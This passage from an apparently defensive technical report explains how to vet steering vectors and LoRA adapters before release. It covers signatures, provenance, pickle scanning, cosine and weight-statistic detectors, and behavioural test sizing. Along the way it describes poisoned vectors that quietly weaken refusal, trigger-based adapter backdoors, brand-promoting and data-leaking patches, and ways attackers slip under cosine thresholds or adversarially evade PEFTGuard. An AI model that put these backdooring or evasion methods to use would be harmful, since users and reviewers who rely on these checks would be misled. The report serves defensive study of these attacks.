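If exact matches aren't possible, the maker can state a tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as a match. A simple measure is the distance between the published vector v and the recomputed vector v′, relative to the length of v:

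ε = |v′ − v| / |v|

With a tolerance of 5%, an attacker could add a component in the anti-refusal direction nearly 5% as long as the vector and still pass the check, at least if the checker's rounding errors were small.

A tolerance stated as a cosine can be looser than it looks. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.99, the component of one at right angles to the other is about 14% of that vector's full length, since √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14. At 0.9999, it is still about 1.4%.

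Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering could go undetected among ordinary rounding differences in quantised models. When they scattered changes evenly through the weights, their test could miss changes to about 0.2% of them, or 16 million weights in a model with eight billion. That share grew as they allowed for more kinds of computer. The test completely missed a targeted change to the table that converts tokens into numbers. They therefore base their own verification method on exact matches.

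They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Makers of steering vectors may be able to find similar settings. The experiments covered only quantisation, so they don't establish how closely the results would match if two parties honestly computed the same steering vector.

Where differences remain, we propose that the maker compute the vector on at least two kinds of hardware, publish the largest difference as the tolerance, and name the hardware and library versions. A user who recomputes the vector should then load their own copy instead of the published one, so that any change hidden within the tolerance never reaches their model. Their copy will have a different digest, so it needs its own record and tests.

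### Why adapters are harder to reproduce

Computing a steering vector takes a single pass over the texts, while training an adapter takes many small updates. Each update starts from the result of the last, so a rounding difference in an early step can grow. Training also involves chance, because software usually fills one of the two LoRA matrices with random starting values and shuffles the training examples.

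A maker who wants others to repeat the training must therefore record the random seed (the number that determines those choices), the order of the data, the library versions and the hardware. With these, someone using the same type of machine may get an identical file. Untampered runs on different hardware can produce noticeably different weights but similar test scores. A tolerance loose enough to accept both sets of weights might also accept a backdoored adapter, and test scores wouldn't reliably reveal the backdoor because a backdoored adapter can score well too.

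Red Hat trained its version of the email-leaking adapter in minutes, so computing time isn't always an obstacle to checking an adapter. Users often lack access to the data, though. The hospital in the earlier example couldn't give its patient notes to every user who wanted to check the adapter.

For adapters, L3 provenance is usually more practical than retraining. The build service can sign a statement containing the digest of the private data, and users trust the service instead of repeating its work.

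### What each proof covers

| What the user wants to establish | Signature | Build provenance at L3 | Exact re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who released the file | Yes, as an account or key holder | No, only which service built it | No |
| Nobody has changed the file since | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stated texts, base model and code produced it | No, this is only the maker's word | Yes, if the statement lists their digests and the user trusts the build service | It proves that they can produce it |
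| The texts are free of poisoning | No | No | No |
| The patched model still refuses harmful requests | No | No | No |

The poisoned version of the lowercase vector passes all three checks. The attacker's signature is valid, an L3 build service accurately lists the digest of the altered texts, and a third party who recomputes the vector gets the published numbers.

The checks miss the attack because they all start from the texts, which the attacker has already altered. SLSA defines a source as something people wrote or reviewed directly, and it doesn't trace provenance any further back. A search program produced the poisoned texts, so strictly speaking they are the output of an earlier, unrecorded build. But the attacker can upload them as if they were written by hand.

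Liu and Tsai acknowledge the same limit for quantised models. If the original weights are malicious and the publisher quantises them honestly, anyone who repeats the quantisation gets the same malicious model.

### Whether signatures give false assurance

Users may take a "Signed" badge to mean "safe", but an attacker can get a signature as easily as anyone else. The risk is greater for patches than for models from NVIDIA or IBM, because a patch's maker is often a stranger.

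CoSAI argues for signing models largely because it makes signers accountable. Users first decide whose claims to trust, and if someone signs a false claim, users can stop trusting that person. Google similarly argued that a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. CoSAI doesn't claim that signing makes a model safe, and its paper states that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

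In practice, it leads back to an account. SLSA explicitly allows pseudonyms, and an attacker can open a new account for each upload. Accountability therefore works best on makers with a reputation to lose and hardly deters someone who plans to upload one file and disappear.

CoSAI also overstates the benefit to producers when it says that signing makes them immune to claims of negligence or liability. A signature is evidence that the producer released those exact files, which could help a plaintiff if the files were harmful.

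Recall is a stronger argument for signing, because it holds even if the name is false. Once someone discovers that the lowercase vector is malicious, users can look for everything else the same account signed. With Sigstore, investigators can also search the public log. Without signatures, they would have to rely on upload names and whatever records the hub kept.

On this evidence, requiring signatures is worthwhile, but reviewers should give a signature no weight when judging how a patch behaves. A badge that reads "Signed by [account name]" would also mislead fewer people than one that reads only "Signed".

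### Signing claims about behaviour

CoSAI proposes using signatures for more than files and build steps. It describes three kinds of signed claim:

- **Integrity:** this model has this digest.
- **Provenance:** someone made this model by this process from these inputs.
- **Property:** this model has a certain property, such as a score on a named test.

Each claim names the person or organisation making it. Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly propose that publishers use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets.

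For the lowercase vector, a testing laboratory could sign a claim that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers about 4% of a set of harmful prompts with the vector applied at layer 18 and strength 2. The claim should include digests of the vector, the base model and the prompts, so that nobody can reuse it for another patch or substitute an easier test. An honest laboratory running the same test on the poisoned vector would get a figure near the 55% that Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured, so such a claim could expose the attack that the other checks miss.

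A signed test result is only as reliable as the person who signs it. A maker could run a weak test, or falsely report the results of a strong one, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI allows other parties to add their own claims, and a result from an independent laboratory deserves more weight than the maker's.

CoSAI expects organisations to start by signing files, then link each signature to those of the model's dependencies, and finally add structured claims that software can check against a policy. A company at the last stage could automatically reject any patch that lacked a jailbreak test from an approved laboratory.

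The tools don't fully support this yet. The OMS format reserves a section for extra information, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as still to come. Sigstore's October 2025 documentation still lists model card signing as a future plan. For now, a maker can put test results in the record and sign it with the other files. An outside laboratory needs to issue a separate attestation tied to the vector's digest, because adding a file to the maker's folder would make the original signature check fail.

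## Inspecting the file and its numbers before it runs

The poisoned lowercase vector can have a valid signature, accurate provenance and numbers that anyone can recompute. A reviewer can still examine the file before loading it into a model. They need to know whether opening it could run code on their computer, and whether its numbers steer the model in a direction the maker didn't disclose.

### Formats that can run code

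A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions create a number or a list. Others import a function by name and call it, which complex objects sometimes require. The format doesn't restrict which function is called, so an attacker can choose one that runs a system command. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has applied the vector to a model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider control of the machine.

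Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of a model's weights. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses for its control vectors, stores numbers and descriptive fields. Neither format relies on instructions that call functions.

A file that holds only data can still change what a model does. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a GGUF file as having a header, a metadata section and the numbers. The metadata can include a chat template, which the software loads automatically and anyone can alter with a standard file editor. The lowercase vector doesn't need a template, so a reviewer who finds one in its file should ask why it is there.

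In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 45% still contained a pickle file. Many of these also had a safetensors copy, so a reviewer should check which file the software will load.

The proposed rule for patches is to refuse pickle files altogether, since safetensors can store both steering vectors and adapters. If the only copy is a pickle file, someone can convert it to safetensors on an isolated computer that holds nothing worth stealing.

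### What a scanner can establish

Most scanners for pickle files look for the names of dangerous functions. A clean result means that the scanner found none of the names on its list. Kellas and colleagues got two backdoored models past two leading scanners, one by using functions that the lists omitted and the other by calling a listed function indirectly.

Scanners also raise false alarms. In a popular model that recognises names in text, Hugging Face's scanner marked some parts as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to read its instructions and then the source code of the library that made it, which few users would do for every download.

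A stricter approach is to allow only approved functions, as a loader in PyTorch, the library behind most open models, does. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15% contained a model that this loader refused to load, and some libraries switch it off to keep their models working. PickleBall instead builds a separate list of approved functions for each library from its source code. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 80% of 252 harmless ones.

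None of these tools checks whether the numbers are harmful. If someone saves the poisoned lowercase vector as safetensors, a scanner will correctly report that the file contains no code.

### Patches that come with their own code

Some patches need code to work. A conditional edit, for example, may include its gate as a hook, which is code that the serving software runs at a chosen layer. A reviewer should treat such a patch as software, however small it is.

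The brand-promoting plugin from Yan and colleagues shows what a code review can and can't find. Its gate multiplies the current activations by a matrix and measures the length of the result. If the length is above a threshold, the plugin adds the brand vector. Otherwise, it adds the refusal vector. The gate installs itself when the software loads the file. A reviewer would find two vectors and a switch in a plugin advertised as having one function, which is a good reason to ask questions. The reviewer couldn't tell from the code which requests trigger the switch, because that depends on the numbers in the matrix.

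Model repositories can also include Python files. In Hugging Face's main library, the setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets these files run with the user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. They started with the files that run when a model loads and traced what those files call, since repositories often contain old scripts that never run. A reviewer can save time by doing the same.

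They also warn that if an attacker alters the cached copy on a user's disk, the altered code can run the next time the model loads, even if the original repository is clean. A reviewer's approval should therefore apply to a digest of the code, and the software should check that digest each time it loads the code.

Automatic code analysers can help find known weaknesses, such as outdated cryptography, but they can't show whether the maker is honest. For a simple gate, it is safer for the reviewer to write the code from the maker's description and import only the numbers. No outside code then runs, but the gate could still open on requests that the maker didn't mention.

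### The length of a steering vector

Once the file is safe to open, a reviewer can check that the lowercase vector has 4,096 numbers and that all of them are valid. The reviewer can then calculate the vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. An unusually long vector has a stronger effect than its stated strength suggests.

This check catches damaged files, scaling mistakes and crude attacks, but it does little against the poisoned vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues made. Seven of the eight were between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as their honest versions, and four of those seven were shorter. The eighth, a vector for bold formatting on Llama, was 1.78 times as long because the honest vector was unusually short. The poisoned vector's length of 3.9 was ordinary, so a reviewer who saw only that file would have had no reason to suspect it.

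### Its direction

The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is more informative. The reviewer estimates that direction on the unpatched base model and can reuse the estimate for any vector made for the same model and layer, but not for others.

Suppose that both versions of the lowercase vector have a length of 4, an illustrative figure close to the 3.9 above. At strength 2, each moves the activations by 8 units in total. By the formula given earlier, the movement towards non-refusal is 8 × cosine, and the movement across it is 8 × √(1 − cosine²):

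| | Honest vector | Poisoned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the anti-refusal direction | 0.007 | 0.48 |
| Movement towards non-refusal | 0.06 units | 3.84 units |
| Movement across it | 8.00 units | 7.02 units |

The poisoned vector pushes nearly 70 times as hard against refusal, but most of its movement is in other directions, which helps explain why it still produces lowercase text.

In all eight pairs of model and behaviour, the honest vector's cosine was between −0.10 and 0.10, while the poisoned vectors averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. A reviewer could reasonably hold back any vector with a cosine above 0.10 for further tests. That threshold is a suggestion based on only two models and four harmless behaviours. An honest vector that makes a model less cautious might also exceed it for a legitimate reason.

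The cosine is also a poor measure of how much harm a vector does. For Spanish on Llama, poisoning raised the cosine by 0.35 and the attack success rate by 19 percentage points. For lowercase, the cosine rose by 0.47, but the attack success rate rose by 51 points.

### Projecting the refusal direction out

A reviewer can also remove the suspicious part of the vector, using the projection formula introduced earlier:

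v′ = v − (v · r)r

For the poisoned lowercase vector, this removes the 3.84 units and leaves the 7.02. The result is the same whether r points towards refusal or away from it, because r appears twice and the signs cancel.

The formula requires r to have length one. If r had length 3, the formula would subtract nine times the correct amount and leave a vector that pushed strongly towards refusal.

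Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied this projection to all their poisoned vectors. On average, it closed 82% of the gap in attack success between the poisoned and honest versions. In three of the eight pairs, the repaired vector did no worse than the honest one. The advertised behaviour changed by at most nine percentage points. Projecting the honest vectors made little difference, so the method does little harm when there is nothing to fix.

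Projection helped much less with the unpoisoned vectors in Li and colleagues' audit. This makes sense because the poisoning program searched specifically for vectors that point along the anti-refusal direction, so removing that direction removes most of what the program added.

### An attacker who knows about the check

An attacker who expects a cosine check can try to stay below the threshold. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on one combination, the lowercase vector for Llama. They reran the poisoning program but made it reject any change that raised the cosine above a fixed limit.

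With a limit of 0.10, the attack success rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the honest vector and 55% for the original attack, so the attacker regained only 3% of the gap between those two. At the loosest limit, 0.30, the program reached a cosine of 0.21 and a success rate of 8.3%.

This is encouraging, but the test favours the defender. The program was still designed to raise the cosine, so a limit on the cosine also limited the attack. A more determined attacker could ignore the cosine and search for changes that make the model answer harmful requests. Such vectors may well exist, since the most harmful features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments barely overlapped with the refusal direction. Until someone tries that attack, a low cosine is good evidence against this poisoning method but weak evidence against others.

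### Asking an AI to read the source texts

Measuring the vector works better than reading the texts behind it, because the AI reviewer described earlier flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. An AI review is still worthwhile, since it costs little to run and would catch a careless attacker. The reviewer should record a clean result as "no obvious problem in the wording", because the texts can look normal even when the vector made from them has a cosine of 0.48.

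### Looking for backdoors in an adapter's weights

An adapter changes many matrices, so it has no single direction to measure, and a backdoor in it may have no effect until its trigger appears. Researchers have therefore looked for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights.

One approach uses singular values, which measure the strength of each of the simple patterns that add up to a matrix. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such patterns for each matrix it changes. Linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task, so a backdoor may concentrate the change in one or two patterns.

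Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculate five statistics for each of four attention matrices:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

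Suppose an adapter has four singular values. If all are 4, the largest has a 25% share and the entropy is 1.39. If they are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same, but the largest has an 81% share and the entropy falls to 0.69. The researchers associate this second kind of pattern with a backdoor.

They combined the resulting 20 numbers in a simple statistical classifier, training a separate one for each model family on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. They then tested each classifier on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. The classifiers for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B made no mistakes.

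The test was easier than screening a public hub would be. The adapters changed only one layer, whereas public ones commonly change every layer. The classifiers were tested on new files, but the poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger as in training. The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

A screening test that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 500 of the 8,530 adapters in Kliukovkin's census.

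### How far the results depend on the base model

Lelle measured how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread across its matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure alone separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all four clean ones. An ordinary processor could check an adapter in under a second without running it.

Lelle reports that the method failed on the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, where its AUC fell from 1.000 to about 0.65. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. None of the 19 statistics tested had an AUC above 0.70, and the best one caught nine of 19 poisoned adapters when set to raise no false alarms.

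On the larger model, the random starting values used in training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Testing more clean adapters wouldn't solve this, because the clean and poisoned scores already overlap. A classifier that combines several statistics might do better, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested theirs only on models with up to three billion parameters.

The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank-16 adapters to other ranks, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A reviewer can read the rank from the configuration file and choose a suitable threshold, but only if someone has already trained clean and poisoned adapters at that rank.

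### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to classify an adapter as clean or backdoored from its weight changes. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several models, tasks and attacks. The network was right 98 to 100% of the time when it had trained on the same kind of attack.

Accuracy often fell sharply when the test conditions changed:

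| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-word triggers | The same attack | 100% |
| Rare-word triggers | Three other kinds of trigger | 50% for each |
| Unusual sentence structure | Biblical writing style | 95% |
| Any three of the four attacks, with a modified method | The fourth | 90 to 95% |
| Ordinary LoRA | AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts its rank | 50% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The AdaLoRA result was even worse, because an AUC of zero means the network scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Training on AdaLoRA files fixed the problem, and training on several attacks helps the network detect new ones, so a hub could maintain a useful detector if it kept adding examples. A single company would find that harder, because each base model with different matrix sizes needs a new network, and in one test Sun and colleagues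 needed 100 example adapters to reach 97% accuracy.

Attackers can evade PEFTGuard by adjusting an adapter's weights, although the PEFTGuard paper describes the detector as robust to this on the grounds that the changes badly damage the adapter. In one of the paper's tests, the attacker trained a copy of the detector and used it to guide the changes. Every altered adapter escaped detection, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%. The backdoor's average success rate fell from almost 100% to 46%, which is a real loss, but many attackers would accept it.

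Weight-based detectors are best used to decide which adapters to examine first. A high score justifies holding an adapter back, but a low score is only weak evidence that the adapter is safe unless the detector's makers tested it on adapters of the same type and rank for the same base model. Even then, the detector may miss a new attack.

### Refusal-direction drift

Another warning sign is a change in the refusal direction itself. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, estimate the direction at each layer twice, once in the base model and once with the adapter loaded. They then calculate

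drift = 1 − cosine between the two directions

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an adapter trained on clean mathematics problems caused moderate drift. Five adapters with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests caused much more. The reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger to run this check, but it requires running the model with the adapter loaded, so it should be done on an isolated machine after the file has passed the earlier checks.

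That comparison includes only one clean adapter, and the researchers don't give a threshold or an error rate. An adapter made in good faith that weakens refusal as a side effect might also drift. A reviewer would want to know about that too, but couldn't infer from the drift that the maker was malicious.

### Whether to repair or reject a suspicious patch

LoRA-Patch also tries to repair the adapter. It leaves the file unchanged and adds steering vectors at the model's last eight layers, mostly in the base model's original refusal direction. Building this repair takes about 15 seconds. The table gives the average attack success rate over five backdoors, for adapters trained on two different tasks:

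| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 50% | 79% | 71% |

The repair lowered accuracy in mathematics by about two points at most, and it worked far better than the three other methods the researchers tried. But the backdoor still worked on 39 to 50% of triggered prompts for the mathematics adapters, and on up to 71% for the others. The repair was weaker when the attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the original. On Llama-3-8B, it then cut attack success by only about a fifth, compared with more than half without that training.

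Other backdoors are easier to remove. Sun and colleagues repaired an adapter that labelled film reviews as positive whenever they contained a certain sentence. They blended its weights with the original model's and trained the result on clean examples, which reduced attack success from 100% to 7% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Further training on clean data alone reduced attack success to 10%. In Huo and colleagues' tests, similar training had almost no effect on backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor an adapter has can't predict whether a repair will work.

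A release gate should therefore reject a patch that shows signs of deliberate tampering. Repairing it would fix only the problem the reviewer found, and whoever put that problem there may have added others. A rejected steering vector is also easy to replace, since anyone can write 20 new text pairs for lowercase and compute a new one.

Repair makes more sense when the maker is trustworthy and the harm is a side effect. The hospital in the earlier example might have no other source for an adapter trained on its notes. Li and Kasneci's cleaning method for steering vectors also suits this case. The repaired version should then go through the gate's tests from the beginning.

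### Brand preference, tool use and other blind spots

The cosine check, the projection and the drift measurement all concern refusal. A patch can do harm without affecting refusal at all.

A reviewer using the cosine check would conclude that Yan and colleagues' plugin makes the model safer. The researchers made its refusal vector the same way others estimate the refusal direction, so the cosine between the two should be close to 1. The plugin's second vector promotes the brand. None of its six training goals concerned refusal, and one kept the vector short, so a length check would be unlikely to help either.

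Projecting the refusal direction out of the brand vector would preserve most of the vector's effect, because the projection removes only one direction out of 4,096. Kaplan's adapter, which makes a model email confidential data to an outsider, doesn't need to change how the model responds to harmful requests, so the model's refusal direction might hardly drift.

A reviewer could build a direction for a particular brand from texts that praise it and texts that don't, then measure the cosine between that direction and the steering vector. But they would have to guess the brand, and they would need another direction for every other preference or action an attacker might choose.

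## Testing what the patched model does

A reviewer who can't guess which brand or action an attacker has chosen can still run the patched model and compare its answers with the base model's. The brand-promoting plugin clearly changed the model's answers to ordinary shopping questions. But behavioural tests cover only the prompts someone tries, so a reviewer has to choose them carefully and decide how much to trust a clean result.

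### What to compare the patch with

Every test should run on the base model and the patched model, with the same prompts. Goyal and Daumé define the effect of a patch as

Δ = m(patched model) − m(base model)

where m is any score, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A score for the patched model alone is hard to interpret. Aidakhmetov and colleagues compare their honest and poisoned lowercase vectors with each other, not with the unsteered model. The 4% of harmful prompts that Llama answered with the honest vector could therefore be its normal rate or a side effect.

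For a steering vector, a reviewer can add a third model to the comparison, steered with a vector they compute themselves. They write 20 new text pairs for the same behaviour, without copying the maker's, and compute the vector at the same layer. If the rebuilt vector weakens refusal as much as the published one, the loss probably comes from steering towards lowercase. If only the published vector weakens it, the maker's texts are the likely cause. One rebuilt vector might be unusual, so making three or four is safer. If one of them works as well as the download, the reviewer can use it instead.

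Rebuilding an adapter means training a new one, which is often impractical without the maker's data.

### Six tests, in order

Developers of steering methods rarely test for safety losses. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of fluency or general ability, two checked a behaviour closely related to the target, and none checked whether that behaviour survived adversarial prompts. The plan proposed here includes all three checks and adds two tests for harm unrelated to refusal.

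The reviewer starts with the declared effect, because a patch that doesn't produce it needs no further testing. The honest lowercase vector succeeded on 83 of 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 74% to 89%, so the result doesn't support a claim of "at least 80%". At the same success rate, raising the lower end to 80% would take about 600 prompts.

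The next tests cover retained abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics and fluent writing. The base model must do well enough on these tests for a loss to be visible. Gemma-2-2B scored zero on school mathematics in Goyal and Daumé's main results, mostly because it ignored the required answer format, so that score could not have fallen. Answer format can also be a problem with the lowercase vector, because a marking script that expects "B" may reject "b". The model would then seem to have lost knowledge when only its formatting had changed. In programming the loss would be real, because many languages are case-sensitive.

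The third test uses plain harmful requests. Some researchers count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I'm sorry". A case-sensitive search will miss "i'm sorry" and count the model's refusals under the lowercase vector as harmful answers. Having a judge read the whole answer is better.

The fourth test puts harmful requests inside jailbreaks, where Goyal and Daumé found losses that plain requests had not revealed. Their 2,500 prompts, 25 for each request, give less information than 2,500 unrelated ones, because a request that works with one jailbreak may well work with another. If the correlation between answers to the same request were 0.2, the prompts would give about as much information as 2,500 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 431 independent ones. Adding new requests therefore helps more than adding jailbreaks, but a reviewer also needs some jailbreaks that the maker hasn't seen.

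The fifth test gives the model dummy tools for email, search and files, and plants invented secrets in the conversation. Each secret should be a unique string, such as a made-up compound name with a number, so software can search every tool call for it. An attacker could encode the data before sending it, so the reviewer should also check any outgoing message the user didn't request. The secrets need to cover several subjects, because Kaplan's adapter reacted to confidential drug research and a test that used only bank details could have missed it.

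The last test checks for bias in recommendations. The reviewer asks the patched model for advice on many kinds of product, counts how often each brand appears in the answers and compares the counts with the base model's. The reviewer doesn't have to guess which brand is affected, but does have to ask about the right kind of product. Comparing how favourably the two models describe each brand would catch a patch that changes the tone of an answer without adding new names.

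### Settings and the range a certificate covers

The results apply only to the settings the reviewer tested. With prompt-only steering, the poisoned lowercase vector produced lowercase answers only slightly more often than the honest one. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues steered every token at the lower strength of 1.75, the poisoned vector produced lowercase answers 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the honest one.

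A reviewer should vary at least three settings:

- **Strength:** the recommended value, and a value on each side of it.
- **Precision:** bfloat16, and any quantised copy that users will run.
- **Token positions:** the prompt only, and every token if the loading software works that way.

Three strengths, two precisions and two choices of token position make 12 combinations. Running all six tests on each would be slow, so testers can run all six at the recommended settings and only the declared-effect test and the two refusal tests at the others.

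The certificate, the signed statement that a patch may be released, should list the settings that passed. For a plain steering vector, it can reasonably allow strengths between two tested values that both passed, but not higher ones, because a vector can work well at one strength and make the model repeat itself at the next. A negative strength reverses the vector and needs its own tests. For a patch with a gate, the certificate should cover only the exact values tested, since a small change could open the gate on different prompts. Combinations with other patches also need separate tests.

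### How many prompts a test needs

If a model answers none of 300 harmful requests, its true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that fits the result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

Comparing two models takes more prompts. If their true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each model is roughly

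n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered: 4% against 10% | 280 |
| Harmful requests answered: 4% against 6% | 1,860 |
| Adidas mentions, as in the plugin's weakest result: 53.3% against 71.1% | 110 |

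Many published tests use 100 prompts, which would give a reviewer only about a 39% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 10%. The poisoned lowercase vector is much easier to catch. Given 20 harmful prompts, the model would answer about 11 with the poisoned vector and one with the honest vector.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the reviewer can count only the prompts on which the models differ. If six change from refusal to compliance and none change the other way, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. In the best case, where the patched model also answers everything the base model answered, about 130 prompts would be enough to distinguish a 4% compliance rate from a 10% one.

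### Rare triggers and the sterility test

These calculations don't help much with backdoors. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. The chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and would then have to notice a single odd answer. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that almost never occurs by accident.

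The same arithmetic applies when drug manufacturers test injections for microbes. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2004 *Guidance for Industry* on sterile drugs gives the example of a batch of 10,000 units, 0.1% of which are contaminated. If a laboratory tests 20 units, the batch has a 98% chance of passing. Even when 10% of units are contaminated, the standard test misses the contamination about one time in ten.

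The 0.1% figure is realistic. American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* (2026) reports that people in the industry put the contamination rate of sterile filling at about one unit in 1,000 in 1986. It argues that a sterility test really shows whether a product is "safe enough". BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* cites the European Pharmacopoeia, under which a pass means only that the laboratory found no microbes in that sample under those conditions. A 2025 European Union regulation on veterinary medicines states that manufacturers should not be able to rely on end testing alone to show sterility.

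A reviewer can test a patch as often as they like, whereas sterility testing uses up the units it examines. But unlike microbial contamination, a backdoor has a trigger that an attacker can choose in order to hide it. Prompts aimed at likely triggers are therefore more useful for finding a backdoor than additional random prompts.

Two laboratory practices would carry over well to testing patches. Laboratories check that their growth medium supports microbes, because otherwise every batch would pass. A reviewer can likewise run the test plan on a patch known to be harmful, such as the poisoned lowercase vector, and confirm that the patch fails. Laboratories also can't discard a positive result just because a repeat test is clean. Under the FDA's guidance, they need conclusive evidence that the contamination came from the test itself, and they should reject the batch if the evidence is inconclusive.

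### How backdoors in adapters respond to probing

Lelle (May 2026) examined how well a tester can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In the message-labelling adapters described earlier, the trigger was the opening phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle trained adapters on 546 clean examples, plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

| Poisoned examples | Share of all training examples | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary messages |
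|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | 97% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 95% |
| 19 | 3.4% | 56% | 95% |
| 23 | 4.0% | 92% | 96% |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100% | 96% |

The figures for 15, 19 and 23 poisoned examples are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one run each. (Lelle's summary gives the share for 25 examples as 4.2%, which matches 23 examples divided by the 546 clean ones.) Accuracy hardly changes, so an ordinary accuracy test can't find the backdoor. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer poisoned examples, reaching 96% success with 15.

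Lelle then tried 42 opening phrases, one of which was the original trigger. The backdoor in the small Qwen model was tied to the term "RFC". With 25 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered it 92% of the time, while citations of other standards with the same structure triggered it only 20% of the time. A tester who tried a few ISO and NIST references might have missed it.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the same training data produced a backdoor that responded mainly to the first word, "per". In one adapter, phrases beginning with a lowercase "per" triggered it 96% of the time. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" triggered it 90% of the time, apparently because "perfunctory" starts with the same token. Lelle can't yet explain why the backdoor responded to different parts of the phrase in the two models, so a tester can't predict which part will matter.

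### Two detectors, and how well they transfer

Lelle's behavioural detector adds probe phrases to the start of malicious messages and measures how often the adapter accepts the messages. The average acceptance rate across all phrases is used to detect backdoors that respond to many phrases, and the gap between the most effective phrase's rate and that average is used to detect backdoors with a narrow trigger. In the main test, Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to avoid flagging any of the four clean adapters.

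The table compares it with Lelle's weight-level detector, described earlier:

| Adapters | Behavioural detector | Weight-level detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Caught 30 of 30 with RFC phrases among the probes, and 25 or 26 without | Caught 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 7B | Caught 6 of 6 with the same threshold | Failed; the best alternative statistic caught 9 of 19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Caught 3 of 3 with the same threshold | Failed, but the average size of the changes caught 3 of 3 |
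| Qwen 1.5B with an unrelated trigger | Caught 3 of 3 with similar phrases among the probes, but was unreliable without them | Not reported |

On the small Qwen model, the weight-level detector caught every backdoor that the behavioural one missed, so the two complement each other. That advantage disappears on the 7B model. The weight-level result on Llama is also weak evidence, because a useless statistic would rank three poisoned adapters above three clean ones by chance in one of every 20 attempts, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

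Lelle concludes that the behavioural detector transfers without adjustment. The results support this for catching backdoors, but almost not at all for avoiding false alarms, because the tests on Qwen 7B and Llama included only one clean adapter each. Even zero false alarms on four clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%.

In the test with the unrelated trigger, the clean adapter's gap was 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so the detector would have wrongly flagged it. The test used 60 malicious messages, so a single phrase that got two of them accepted was enough to cause this false alarm. When a score is just above the threshold, a reviewer should run more messages.

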